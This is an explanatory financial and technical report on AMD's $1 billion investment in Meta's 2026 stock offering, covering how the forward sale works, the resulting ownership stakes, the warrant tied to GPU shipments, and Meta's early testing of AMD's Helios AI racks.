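# AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta and its link to Helios racks and EPYC processors

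## The companies, the products and the October 2026 announcement

On 27 October 2026 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chip designer, announced that it would invest $1 billion in Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, through an equity offering, in which a company sells shares to raise money. Meta is one of AMD's largest customers, and most of the announcement concerned the hardware that AMD sells to it. Meta had installed the first of AMD's Helios systems, which are racks of AI chips built to work as one machine, and was testing them. It had also deployed "millions" of AMD's EPYC server processors over several generations. AMD expected a broader deployment of Helios "in the near future", according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026). AMD did not say when that deployment would happen or how many systems it would include,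 according to *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Meta was already using some of the other AMD products in the announcement. EPYC processors supported the computing behind Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Instinct chips, AMD's line for AI work, were in production use for training models and for the ranking and recommendation engines in Meta's services. A custom Instinct chip for Meta's own workloads and an EPYC processor code-named "Verano" were still to come. AMD also expected the joint work to shape its next Instinct generation, the MI500 series. *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026) described joint work on ROCm, AMD's software for programming its AI chips, through PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models.

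### Supplier and customer

AMD designs processors, has other firms manufacture them, and sells them to computer makers and data-center operators. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $13.4 billion, 45% more than a year earlier, and $8.5 billion of that came from data centers (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Sales to data centers had nearly doubled in a year, while revenue from PC and gaming chips fell (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD's growth therefore depends heavily on data centers, a market with few buyers of the largest size. Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, told analysts in February that "only a handful" of companies were building at Meta's scale.

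Meta, one of that handful, expects capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. That is roughly two and a half times AMD's annual revenue, which would be about $54 billion at its third-quarter pace of $13.4 billion a quarter. Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $34.9 billion, more than the cash its business brought in, which left free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion, according to 孙 (2026), in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*. Meta was then building four computing clusters of more than one gigawatt each. One reason for the expansion is Muse, which more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up within about six weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gave Muse's heavy use of computing as one reason Meta had not yet launched it worldwide.

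Neither company relies solely on the other. Meta (2026) described a "portfolio approach" when it signed its large supply agreement with AMD in February, in which it combines hardware from several suppliers with its own chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also supplies Meta and pledged $3 billion to the same share sale. AMD also sells Helios to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle.

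### What the chips and racks do

A CPU (central processing unit) is a computer's general-purpose processor. It runs a program's instructions one after another, or in a moderate number of parallel streams, and can handle almost any kind of task. EPYC is AMD's line of server CPUs. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has far more arithmetic units, each simpler, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits AI models because most of the work in training (adjusting a model's internal numbers using data) and inference (running the finished model to answer a request) is multiplying very large tables of numbers. Instinct is AMD's line of data-center GPUs.

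An AI data center needs both GPUs and CPUs. CPUs prepare the data, feed it to the GPUs and run the ordinary software around the model. Agents add to the CPU's share of the work. Muse, for example, can operate web pages, handle email and book trips, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. A GPU runs the model that chooses the next step, but a CPU opens the page, executes the code or stores the result. AMD makes this argument in a promotional article about its work with Meta, 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026). AMD sells CPUs and so has reason to stress their importance, but the division of labor it describes is real. It also explains why an announcement about AI hardware gave so much room to CPUs, which are not AI chips.

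A rack is the tall cabinet that holds the servers in a data center. Operators have traditionally chosen servers, switches and cooling separately and fitted them together. Large AI models make that harder, because a single model can be spread over dozens of GPUs that must constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. To avoid this, chipmakers offer rack-scale systems, in which they design the GPUs, CPUs, network, power supply, cooling and software together and sell the rack as one product. Helios joins 72 Instinct GPUs with EPYC CPUs and AMD's own networking chips. Nvidia's competing rack also holds 72 GPUs (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*). Meta contributed to the design of Helios as well as buying it, since AMD built the system on an open rack standard that Meta published through the Open Compute Project,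 an industry group that shares data-center designs.

A claim about one of these products may not apply to the others. A company can own millions of CPUs but only a few Helios racks, and a GPU in an older server is not a Helios system.

### Why the contracts count gigawatts

Lilly (2026) reported in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* that Su described the work with Meta as building and deploying infrastructure "at gigawatt scale". A gigawatt is a billion watts of power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity. Equipment that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. There are good reasons to measure a customer's chip purchases in gigawatts, though it looks odd at first.

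One reason to measure these plans in gigawatts rather than chips is that electricity often limits how much equipment a data center can run. A data center has fixed power and cooling capacity, which its owner has to arrange long before the chips arrive. In November an analyst asked Su whether AMD's customers would have the money and land for the roughly three gigawatts of AMD equipment planned for 2027. She replied that AMD had planned the build-up with them, including the land and power, and knew which data centers the GPUs would go to.

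The contracts also run for years. AMD's agreement with Meta covers several generations of GPUs, some of which AMD has not finished designing. A fixed number of chips would mean little if later chips did several times the work of earlier ones and drew more power, so the commitment is measured in gigawatts, which leaves open how many chips of each generation AMD will supply.

Gigawatts also convert roughly into money. On its February call with analysts, AMD (2026) put its revenue from the Meta deployment at "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". That is a wide range, so any total calculated from it should also be given as a range.

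Gigawatts measure power, and a gigawatt of newer GPUs will normally do more work than a gigawatt of older ones, so two deployments of equal power can differ considerably in computing capacity. Companies also don't always count the same equipment. Some figures cover the chips, while others cover a whole site with its cooling. In its February release, AMD refers to "6 gigawatts of AMD Instinct GPUs" without defining what else the number includes. The four Meta clusters of more than a gigawatt each are whole installations, so subtracting AMD's gigawatts from them would not give the share of other suppliers.

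### Shares and warrants

In February, AMD gave Meta a warrant to buy AMD shares, and in October AMD agreed to buy shares in Meta.

AMD will pay about the market price for its $1 billion of Meta stock and, like any other buyer, will bear the risk that the price later falls. If the shares drop 20% below what AMD paid, its investment will be worth $800 million.

A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price. Meta's warrant lets it buy AMD shares for one cent each, which makes it close to a gift of stock with conditions attached. If AMD's stock stood at $100, Meta would gain $99.99 a share. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share makes theirs a smaller part of the company. The warrant vests, or becomes usable, in stages as AMD ships GPUs to Meta and as AMD's share price passes set levels. Meta owns the shares in a stage only after that stage has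 vested and Meta has exercised it.

In the October deal, AMD pays cash for Meta shares. Meta earns its AMD shares by buying GPUs under terms the companies set eight months earlier, so the October deal is not a swap of stakes.

### Timeline

- 24 February 2026: AMD (2026) and Meta announced a supply agreement for up to six gigawatts of Instinct GPUs, with shipments for the first gigawatt to begin in the second half of the year. AMD issued Meta the warrant, for up to 160 million AMD shares, as part of the agreement.
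- 23 July 2026: AMD (2026) launched Helios at an event in San Francisco and said that the racks were in production. Meta had by then begun to test its workloads on them.
- 26 October 2026: Meta launched offerings of about $35 billion in common stock and convertible preferred stock to finance its AI expansion, according to Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). Meta disclosed that Nvidia, AMD and the chipmaker Broadcom had expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion between them. In a notice dated the same day Meta (2026) announced the pricing of the offerings.
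- 27 October 2026: AMD announced its $1 billion investment and the first Helios installations at Meta. Nvidia announced its $3 billion on the same day.
- 3 November 2026: AMD reported its third-quarter results. Su told analysts that a group of lead customers, Meta among them, had brought their first Helios racks online.

When AMD made its announcement in October 2026, the supply agreement was eight months old, Meta had been testing Helios since at least July, and the price of the new shares was already public.

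### The questions to settle

The phrase "$1 billion in Meta's equity offering" gives the size of AMD's investment but not the kind of stock. Meta was selling two kinds, and its notice of 26 October offered common shares through forward sale agreements, under which the company can receive its money later than investors pay theirs. Judging the deal also requires knowing whether AMD made a non-binding expression of interest, announced an intention to buy, or completed a purchase.

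On 27 October, Su described Helios as "now running at Meta", while according to the same announcement the first systems were installed and under test. These can both be true, since a system under test is running, but a test installation is much smaller than a data center that serves users and worth much less to AMD. The "millions" of EPYC processors also need careful reading, because the figure is a running total over several generations of chips and AMD had already used the same word in February.

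Whether AMD's $1 billion investment secured new orders depends on what Meta had already agreed to buy in February, and on whether AMD announced any quantity in October beyond the February agreement. News reports presented the investment together with the hardware, so a reader could easily conclude that the money had secured new orders.

The deal is contested mainly because money flows in both directions. Meta pays AMD for chips, AMD pays for Meta's shares, and AMD has promised Meta some of its own shares if the chip purchases go ahead. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) collected several views on the day of the offering. Ryan Lee of the fund provider Direxion was not surprised by the chipmakers' interest, because they need customers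 like Meta to keep spending. Bob Lang, who runs an options-trading service, also thought the chipmakers had a stake in their biggest customers' ability to raise money. Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, said investors need to know how much of a supplier's revenue reflects independent demand and how much depends on money from companies in the same circle.

Lee and Lang give AMD a plausible motive, but this does not show that AMD's money paid for its own sales. To show that, one would have to compare the $1 billion with what Meta spends on AMD hardware and ask whether Meta would have bought less without the investment.

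## Working out what AMD bought and on what terms

Meta sold two kinds of stock at different prices and arranged to receive the money for them at different times. The kind AMD chose determines what its $1 billion bought and when Meta receives the money.

### The parts of Meta's offering

On Monday 26 October, Meta launched two stock sales. In one it offered $22.5 billion of Class A common stock, its ordinary publicly traded shares. In the other it offered 250 million depositary shares, which it priced at $50 each, for a total of $12.5 billion. Each depositary share represents one-twentieth of a share of mandatory convertible preferred stock. Preferred stock usually ranks ahead of common stock for dividends, and this kind must convert into common stock on a set date, which is 15 August 2029 according to *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock* (Deutscher, 2026).

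Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had given non-binding indications of interest in buying up to a combined $5 billion of Meta's Class A stock. With an indication of interest, a large investor tells the seller before the price is set that it may buy, and roughly how much. Meta did not divide the $5 billion among the three companies and warned that each might buy a different amount or nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026).

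The $5 billion was an indication, not a commitment, although AMD and Nvidia named sums totaling $4 billion the next day. Nvidia also announced wider work with Meta on Muse. The remaining $1 billion is the most Broadcom could have bought under that indication, not a confirmed purchase.

Later that Monday, Meta raised the common stock sale to $25 billion, or 40 million shares at $625 each. Together with the $12.5 billion of depositary shares, this brought the total to $37.5 billion. Some news reports give $35 billion, which was the total before the increase.

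The underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, also had options to buy more common stock and another 37.5 million depositary shares, or 15% of the depositary issue. Deutscher gives the common stock option as "3.375 billion additional shares", but the unit must be dollars, because Meta has only about 2.5 billion shares in all and $3.375 billion is 15% of the original $22.5 billion.

The largest part of the plan, a sale of up to $60 billion of new non-voting Class C stock, had not begun. Meta intends to sell these shares through an at-the-market program, gradually and at the market price on the day. It had signed no agreement for the program and did not expect to start it before the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). Adding this $60 billion to the first $35 billion gives the $95 billion in headlines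 such as Hoffman's *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (2026). The increase in the common stock sale brings the total to $97.5 billion.

| Part | Size | Price | When Meta is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A common stock | $25 billion | $625 a share | When the forward sale settles, by 19 November 2027 |
| Depositary shares | $12.5 billion | $50 each | When that sale closes |
| Class C stock | Up to $60 billion | Market price on the day | Not before 2027, on terms still to be agreed |

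Excluding the underwriters' options, only the $12.5 billion of depositary shares, about an eighth of the $95 billion plan, was due to bring Meta cash at closing. Treating the full $95 billion as money raised therefore overstates the amount.

### Why Meta wanted the money

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier. Operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion, but much of that fall came from a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating income would have been about $22.9 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

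The strain came from data centers. Gerut (2026) noted in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital expenditure nearly doubled in a year. That turned free cash flow negative, down from $10.63 billion a year earlier. The third-quarter figures imply that the business generated about $32.8 billion in three months, $2.1 billion less than the $34.9 billion Meta spent on equipment and buildings.

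Meta generated $97 billion of operating cash in the first nine months of 2026. It forecast spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the full year, having just raised the lower end from $130 billion. At the same pace, operating cash would reach about $129 billion for the year, $6 billion to $16 billion less than the forecast spending. The actual gap will probably be smaller, because Meta expects its fourth quarter to be much stronger than its third, with revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion.

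Meta also held about $82 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September. It could have covered a gap of that size without selling a share, so the offering seems intended more for later spending than to pay this year's bills. Ralph Schackart, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, took a similar view in a note quoted by MarketWatch, saying the share sales would "significantly expand Meta's funding flexibility" on top of its cash flow and debt. He expected investors to stay wary of further fundraising. Ryan Lee of Direxion added that capital on this scale is becoming scarce, so Meta has to compete with other AI developers for money as well as chips.

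Selling new shares is one of several ways Meta pays for its expansion. It also borrows and shares the cost of some sites with partners. Deutscher reported that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital had committed $7 billion to Hyperion, Meta's largest data-center campus, and that Meta planned a similar partnership with the asset manager BlackRock in Texas. Meta had not held a public sale of new stock since 2013, according to 孙, citing the news site Semafor.

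AMD's contribution is small compared with these sums. Meta's capital expenditure averaged about $380 million a day in the third quarter, so $1 billion would cover less than three days of spending at that rate.

### How many shares $1 billion buys

At the offering price the calculation is short:

- $1 billion ÷ $625 = 1.6 million shares
- 1.6 million ÷ 40 million = 4% of the common stock offering

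It assumes that AMD bought common stock and that it paid the same price as everyone else. Meta's disclosure supports the first assumption, since it described the chipmakers as interested in Class A shares. AMD's phrase, "Meta's equity offering", could refer to either common stock or depositary shares. If AMD had spent its $1 billion on depositary shares at $50 each, it would have 20 million of them, or 8% of that sale, and would have to wait until 2029 for them to convert into common stock. Nothing in the coverage suggests that it did, but the conclusion that AMD bought Class A shares is still an inference from what it said it might buy.

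*Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a small research newsletter, put the three companies' interest at the public price, which would rule out a private discount. All buyers got a discount, since $625 was 2.7% below the previous Friday's close of about $642. The stock fell 1.9% on Monday, to roughly $630, so much of that gap had gone before Meta set the price. The stock closed at $620 on Tuesday, when AMD made its announcement. At that price, AMD's 1.6 million shares would have been worth $992 million, a paper loss of $8 million before AMD had paid for them.

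AMD's $1 billion is 4% of the common stock sale, 2.7% of the two October sales together and about 1% of the whole $97.5 billion plan. The 4% figure is the useful one because it compares AMD with the other buyers of the same security. Nvidia's $3 billion comes to 4.8 million shares, or 12% of the common stock sale. If the three chipmakers had bought the full $5 billion, they would have taken 8 million shares, or a fifth of the sale.

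### Whether Meta needed AMD as a buyer

Investors asked for about five times the number of shares on sale, according to Dina (2026) in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta*, which cites a Bloomberg story based on people familiar with the offering. Taken at face value, that is about $125 billion of orders for $25 billion of stock. Without AMD, the banks would have had to sell another 1.6 million shares to investors whose orders exceeded the supply by about $100 billion.

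The real surplus was probably smaller, because large investors often ask for more than they want when they expect the banks to cut back their orders. The news of the chipmakers' interest, which came out at the launch, may also have encouraged other investors to order. The order book doesn't show how much of the demand came from that news rather than from ordinary interest in Meta's stock. But even if half of the reported demand was inflated, Meta could have sold AMD's portion many times over.

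The 15 largest allocations made up about 70% of the shares, and more than half of the offering went to long-term investors and existing shareholders, according to 杨 in *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购*, which also relays Bloomberg. Seventy percent of the offering is 28 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million for each of the 15. AMD's 1.6 million would be a little below that average. AMD may have been one of the 15, but the report did not identify them.

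### The forward sale, step by step

In an ordinary share offering the company creates new shares, investors pay for them, and the company has the money within days. Meta's forward sale agreements put two banks between the company and the investors. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) set out the terms, and the sale works like this:

1. Meta signs agreements with two "forward purchasers", Morgan Stanley Capital Services and Goldman Sachs. It promises to deliver shares to them later, and they promise to pay for them then.
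2. The forward purchasers, or their affiliates, borrow existing Class A shares from investors who already own them.
3. They pass 40 million shares to the underwriters, who sell them to the public at $625. Meta expected this sale to close on 29 October 2026.
4. The buyers, AMD presumably among them, pay $25 billion in total and receive their shares. Meta receives nothing at this stage.
5. On one or more dates up to 19 November 2027, Meta issues new shares and delivers them to the forward purchasers, who pay it about $24.9 billion, before expenses.
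6. The forward purchasers use the new shares to repay the investors who lent them the old ones.

The $24.9 billion works out to about $622.50 a share, roughly $2.50 below the public price. The difference is most likely the underwriters' fee. The final sum may change a little, because contracts of this kind usually adjust the price for interest and dividends until the company settles them.

The arrangement fixes a price close to $625 for shares that Meta need not issue for a year. If Meta's stock falls to $500 in the meantime, the forward purchasers still owe it the agreed amount, but if the stock rises to $800, Meta will have sold for less than the market price. Existing shareholders also keep their full percentage of the company until Meta delivers the new shares.

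AMD would have paid its $1 billion at the closing, but that cash goes to the banks' side of the transaction. The forward purchasers pay Meta separately and later, at a time Meta can largely choose. AMD's 4% of the sale corresponds to about $996 million of the $24.9 billion. If Meta settles everything on the last permitted day, it receives that money nearly thirteen months after AMD paid. If it settles in parts, it receives some of the money sooner.

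AMD did not pay Meta the $1 billion in October, because the sale had not yet closed. Meta therefore can't have used the proceeds to buy its first Helios systems, which it had installed before AMD's announcement. It could spend the proceeds on AMD hardware in 2027, or on anything else. The offering could still affect Meta's purchases in late 2026, since a company that knows it will receive $24.9 billion can spend more freely before the money arrives.

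### AMD's share of ownership and votes

Turning 1.6 million shares into a percentage of Meta takes a count of all its shares. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed in the spring, gave these figures for 24 April 2026:

- Class A: 2,196,045,588 shares, with one vote each
- Class B: 342,377,716 shares, with ten votes each

Zuckerberg controls Meta through its Class B stock. Both classes are shares in the same business, so AMD's ownership percentage has to be based on their combined total. Dividing by Class A alone would give 0.073%, which is too high. Voting power is a separate calculation because each Class B share carries ten votes. Class A has about 2,196 million votes and Class B has about 3,424 million.

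| Measure | Total | AMD's 1.6 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| All shares, April 2026 | 2,538 million | 0.063% |
| All shares after Meta issues 40 million more | 2,578 million | 0.062% |
| All votes, April 2026 | 5,620 million | 0.028% |

The April count is some months old, but Meta would have to add or retire a very large number of shares to change these percentages noticeably. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), an October notice to shareholders, states that seven Chan Zuckerberg holding companies owned 315,826,951 Class B shares and held about 56.1% of the votes. At ten votes per Class B share, the April count gives nearly the same share of the votes, 56.2%.

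Those holding companies have almost two thousand times as many votes as AMD's shares would carry. In October they used those votes to approve the new Class C stock by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. AMD's stake therefore gives it no practical influence over Meta, including over whose chips Meta buys. Any influence AMD has there comes from being a supplier.

The Class C stock will increase the number of shares AMD holds without changing the value of its holding. Meta plans to create the class on 19 January 2027 and give every holder one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they own. If AMD still has its 1.6 million Class A shares then, it will receive 1.6 million Class C shares. Meta will have about twice as many shares, so the price of each should fall by roughly half. Comparing only the Class A price in February 2027 with the $625 that AMD paid per share would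 therefore wrongly suggest a large loss.

### Closing, lock-up and special rights

On 27 October, with the price already public, AMD announced that it would invest. This was firmer than its earlier non-binding indication, but the purchase was still to come. It would have been completed on or after 29 October if the offering closed on time.

It is unconfirmed whether AMD completed the purchase. On 29 October the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 published a one-line report, *美国证券交易委员会文件显示：Meta Platforms发行4000万股A类普通股* (2026), on a US regulatory filing about Meta's issue of 40 million Class A shares, which matches the number in the offering. The report did not mention AMD. It also does not show that Meta had already delivered new shares under the forward sale, because the Chinese verb 发行 can refer to an offering as well as to the issue of new stock. It is reasonable to assume that AMD completed the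 purchase, since it had announced it publicly two days before the expected closing.

AMD's accounts should eventually settle the matter. Its third quarter ended in September, so that quarter's balance sheet cannot include shares bought in late October, although AMD could describe the purchase in a note. The balance sheet for the end of 2026 is the first that could include them. AMD is unlikely to make a separate ownership filing, because US rules require one from investors who hold more than 5% of a class of voting stock, and AMD would hold less than 0.1%.

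No lock-up on AMD has been confirmed, and neither has any special right, such as a board seat, a right to information or a right to buy more shares later. A lock-up is a promise not to sell shares for a set period, and it would matter here because an investor that must hold for a year has made a bigger commitment than one that can sell the next morning. In a public offering, the company and its executives usually sign lock-ups with the underwriters, while ordinary buyers do not, so a report that mentions a lock-up in Meta's offering may be referring to Meta's own promise. EconoTimes mentioned no lock-up or special rights for AMD in its summary of Meta's disclosure, but a short news story could easily leave them out. The type of sale is better evidence that AMD has neither, because buyers in a public offering receive the same shares on the same terms, and AMD would need a separate contract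 to get anything more. Both points remain unknown until a filing from either company settles them.

### What "tied to" would have to mean

AMD presented the $1 billion investment and the Helios and EPYC hardware in the same announcement. Describing the investment as "tied to" the hardware could mean only that, or it could mean that a contract makes one depend on the other, for example that AMD pays only if Meta accepts a certain number of racks, or that Meta must spend the money on AMD chips. The second meaning is a much larger claim and needs a document that contains the condition.

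The February warrant is a contract of that kind, because it vests only as AMD ships GPUs to Meta. AMD (2026) reported the warrant to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a "material definitive agreement", the category for important contracts outside a company's ordinary business. No comparable document linking the October investment to orders for Helios or EPYC has become public. Meta's 26 October disclosure suggests there was no such link, since AMD was then free to buy no shares at all. A side agreement remains possible, and $1 billion may be too small for AMD to have to report one separately. Without such a document, the evidence shows only that the investment and the orders were announced together.

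## Checking how far Helios has got at Meta

The only new fact about Helios in AMD's October announcement was that Meta had installed its first racks. The testing, the custom GPU and the plan for gigawatts of equipment were all public by July. The size of the step from testing to installation depends on what is in a rack, which GPU Meta's racks hold and how many racks make up a gigawatt.

### Inside the rack

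A Helios rack contains 18 compute trays, each with four Instinct MI455X GPUs and one sixth-generation EPYC CPU, code-named "Venice". This gives the rack 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs. Six more trays hold the switches that connect the GPUs, according to AMD's brochure for the system.

AMD put so many GPUs in one rack because the largest models do not fit on a single GPU. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. An MI455X GPU has 432 gigabytes of memory, and the model also needs memory for every request in progress.

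AMD's previous generation of GPUs came in groups of eight, and traffic between groups had to cross the data center's slower general network. In Helios, data passes through only one switch between any two GPUs. All 72 GPUs can also share memory over UALink, an open standard for linking AI chips, according to the hardware site StorageReview. Software can then treat the rack much like one large GPU.

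Engineers call the links inside a rack "scale-up" and the links between racks "scale-out". A Helios rack has 260 terabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth and 43 of scale-out, so a model runs best when its heaviest traffic stays inside one rack. The scale-out links use AMD's Pensando network cards, with up to three 800-gigabit-per-second connections for each GPU. Across the rack's 72 GPUs, that comes to 21.6 terabytes per second, half of the advertised 43, because AMD counts both directions. Comparing the 43 with another system's one-way figure would therefore overstate Helios's relative scale-out bandwidth by a factor of two.

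Almost everything in the rack is liquid-cooled, including the busbar, the 50-volt metal bar that feeds power to the trays. The rack needs 385 liters of coolant a minute to carry away up to 245 kilowatts of heat, according to ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware. Those figures are consistent, since plain water at that flow would warm by about 9°C. The cooling connectors join automatically when a technician slides a tray in. A building can't take Helios racks without liquid cooling and very heavy power cabling, so the pace of deployment depends on construction as well as chip supply.

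The rack's frame follows Meta's open standard, Open Rack Wide, and is twice the usual width. AMD (2025) said the extra width spreads the weight over more floor and makes the equipment easier to service. According to AMD's technical introduction to Helios, it was the first product to adopt the standard. Meta presented the design in October 2025, although AMD's July 2026 article on the partnership dates the presentation to "earlier this year".

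AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the release for the July launch event, lists PyTorch and several other common AI toolkits as already working on the MI455X through ROCm.

AMD published projected specifications in October 2025 and final ones in July 2026:

| Helios rack, 72 GPUs | Projected, October 2025 | Shipping version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 31 terabytes | 31 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4 petabytes per second | About 1.7 petabytes per second |
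| Peak compute, 4-bit numbers | 2.9 exaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
| Peak compute, 8-bit numbers | 1.4 exaflops | 1.4 exaflops |
| Scale-up links | 260 terabytes per second | 260 terabytes per second |
| Scale-out links | 43 terabytes per second | 43 terabytes per second |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and the peak figures are theoretical maximums that real programs do not reach. The one large change is in memory bandwidth, the speed at which the GPUs can read their own memory. Bandwidth matters because a GPU answering requests often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. ServeTheHome puts the improvement at about 21%, which matches the rounded rack totals, but the figures per GPU (23.3 terabytes per second, up from 19.6) give 19%. Articles that quote 1.4 petabytes per second are using the old projection.

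### Helios against Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack

According to StorageReview, the MI455X has 50% more memory than the Rubin GPU in Nvidia's competing rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. That implies 288 gigabytes for each Rubin GPU and about 20.7 terabytes for a rack, against 31.1 for Helios. Memory is AMD's clearest advantage, and its position on computing speed is weaker. Amir (2026), in *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, gives AMD the lead in compute only when comparing single GPUs. Since both racks have the same number of GPUs, a lead per chip ought to carry over to the rack. If it doesn't, the two comparisons probably use different number formats or different published peaks, so it helps to check which format a figure uses.

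AMD's main commercial claim is that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the leading competitor. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to a footnote in the July release, the competitor is Vera Rubin and the result is an estimate by AMD's own performance laboratory. The estimate covers one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with long inputs, and uses AMD's projection of the hourly cost of each system's GPUs. The price assumption can matter as much as the hardware, because a rack that was no faster but 23% cheaper to rent would also deliver 30% more tokens per dollar. For a related claim about throughput per GPU, AMD compared its own modeling of Helios with modeled specifications published by Nvidia, so neither figure came from a measured run.

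In October 2025, AMD advertised up to 36 times the performance of the previous generation for Helios, but it was comparing a rack of 72 GPUs with a group of eight. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, so the claimed gain per GPU is up to four times.

Meta may soon be able to compare the two systems. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), published eight days before AMD's announcement, described Prometheus, Meta's largest AI cluster, in New Albany, Ohio. The cluster had hundreds of thousands of GPUs on two Nvidia platforms, and a third, based on Vera Rubin, was due soon. The paper did not list Helios among the cluster's platforms, so Meta has probably put its AMD racks somewhere else.

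### The standard GPU and Meta's custom one

The standard GPU in Helios is the MI455X, part of AMD's MI450 series. Meta has also ordered a custom GPU from that series. In February, AMD (2026) said the first gigawatt of Meta's supply agreement would use this custom GPU, Venice CPUs and the Helios design.

AMD assembles its large processors from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that it can combine in different ways. On the company's February call with analysts, Su said engineers had designed the custom GPU by starting from Meta's highest-volume workloads and choosing a combination of chiplets to suit them, with further changes to the circuit board and the system. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, added that the custom GPU needed no additional tape-out, the expensive step in which a designer sends a finished chip layout to the factory. This suggests that the custom GPU reuses silicon AMD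 was already making for the standard version, rather than being a chip designed from scratch, which would take years.

AMD has not published the custom GPU's memory, speed or power use. The specifications above are for the MI455X, and Meta's version could differ in any of them.

AMD has not disclosed which of the two GPUs is in the racks that Meta has installed. Three pieces of evidence point to the standard one:

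- The Helios that AMD launched in July, when Meta was already testing the system, contains the MI455X.
- The October announcement put the custom GPU in the future. Meta "will deploy" it, in the words of Dina's report.
- On 3 November Su told analysts that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume, and in the same sentence named Meta among the customers whose first racks were online. Kovar's account of the call does not mention shipments of the custom GPU.

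Meta's racks more likely contain the standard GPU than the custom one, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Su was speaking about five customers at once, and some of Meta's racks could contain early samples of the custom GPU.

In February, AMD said it would begin production shipments of both the MI455X and the custom GPU in the second half of 2026. It has confirmed this for the MI455X. If Meta's first racks contain only that chip, they do not show that the custom GPU has started shipping, and they may not be part of the first gigawatt as AMD described it in February.

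### From the laboratory to volume

A large customer takes a new system through several stages before depending on it. The stages overlap and companies name them differently, but their order is fairly constant.

| Stage | What happens | Meta and Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory validation | Engineers check chips, racks and software under controlled conditions | Under way by July 2026 |
| Installation | Technicians connect racks to power, cooling and networks at the customer's site | First racks in place by 27 October |
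| Testing | The customer runs its own models on the installed racks and looks for faults | Under way on 27 October |
| Production use | The racks serve users or train models the customer depends on | Not confirmed |
| Volume | The customer adds racks by the hundred or thousand | Still to come on 27 October |

In February, AMD was still validating Helios hardware and software, and customers had not yet received samples. By July, Meta had "early access" and had begun testing and validating workloads on Helios racks, while also checking Venice servers in its own labs. AMD did not say in July where the Helios racks were. In October, it said they were at Meta, and EconoTimes described them as installed at Meta's facilities.

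Su's phrase "now running at Meta" fits the testing stage. Lilly quotes Su as also saying, in the same sentence, that AMD was taking the partnership "to a new scale". This refers to the partnership's future, since the broader deployment still had no date.

AMD uses the word "production" in two senses. In July it said Helios was "in production", meaning that factories were making it. In October it said Meta used Instinct GPUs "in production", meaning that live services depended on them, but it was referring to GPUs that Meta already had. AMD had not reported that Helios racks were serving Meta's users, though combining the two statements could suggest it had.

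Testing is slow partly because a small installation reveals little about how a large one will behave. Lee and colleagues report that Meta's Nvidia systems run for about 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. At that rate, a single rack of 72 GPUs would run for 750 hours, or about a month, between interruptions. A training job on 100,000 GPUs would stop roughly every 32 minutes, since a fault in one machine can halt the whole job. Helios may be more or less reliable, but Meta could run a few racks for weeks without seeing the rarer faults. It will need many more racks to learn whether Helios can support a long training run.

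### What AMD said in November

On the 3 November call, Su said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online "quickly". She also said customers were running their latest models and workloads on Helios, and that AMD was seeing "very strong performance". Wheatley (2026) reported in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that all five companies were using the racks in their data centers.

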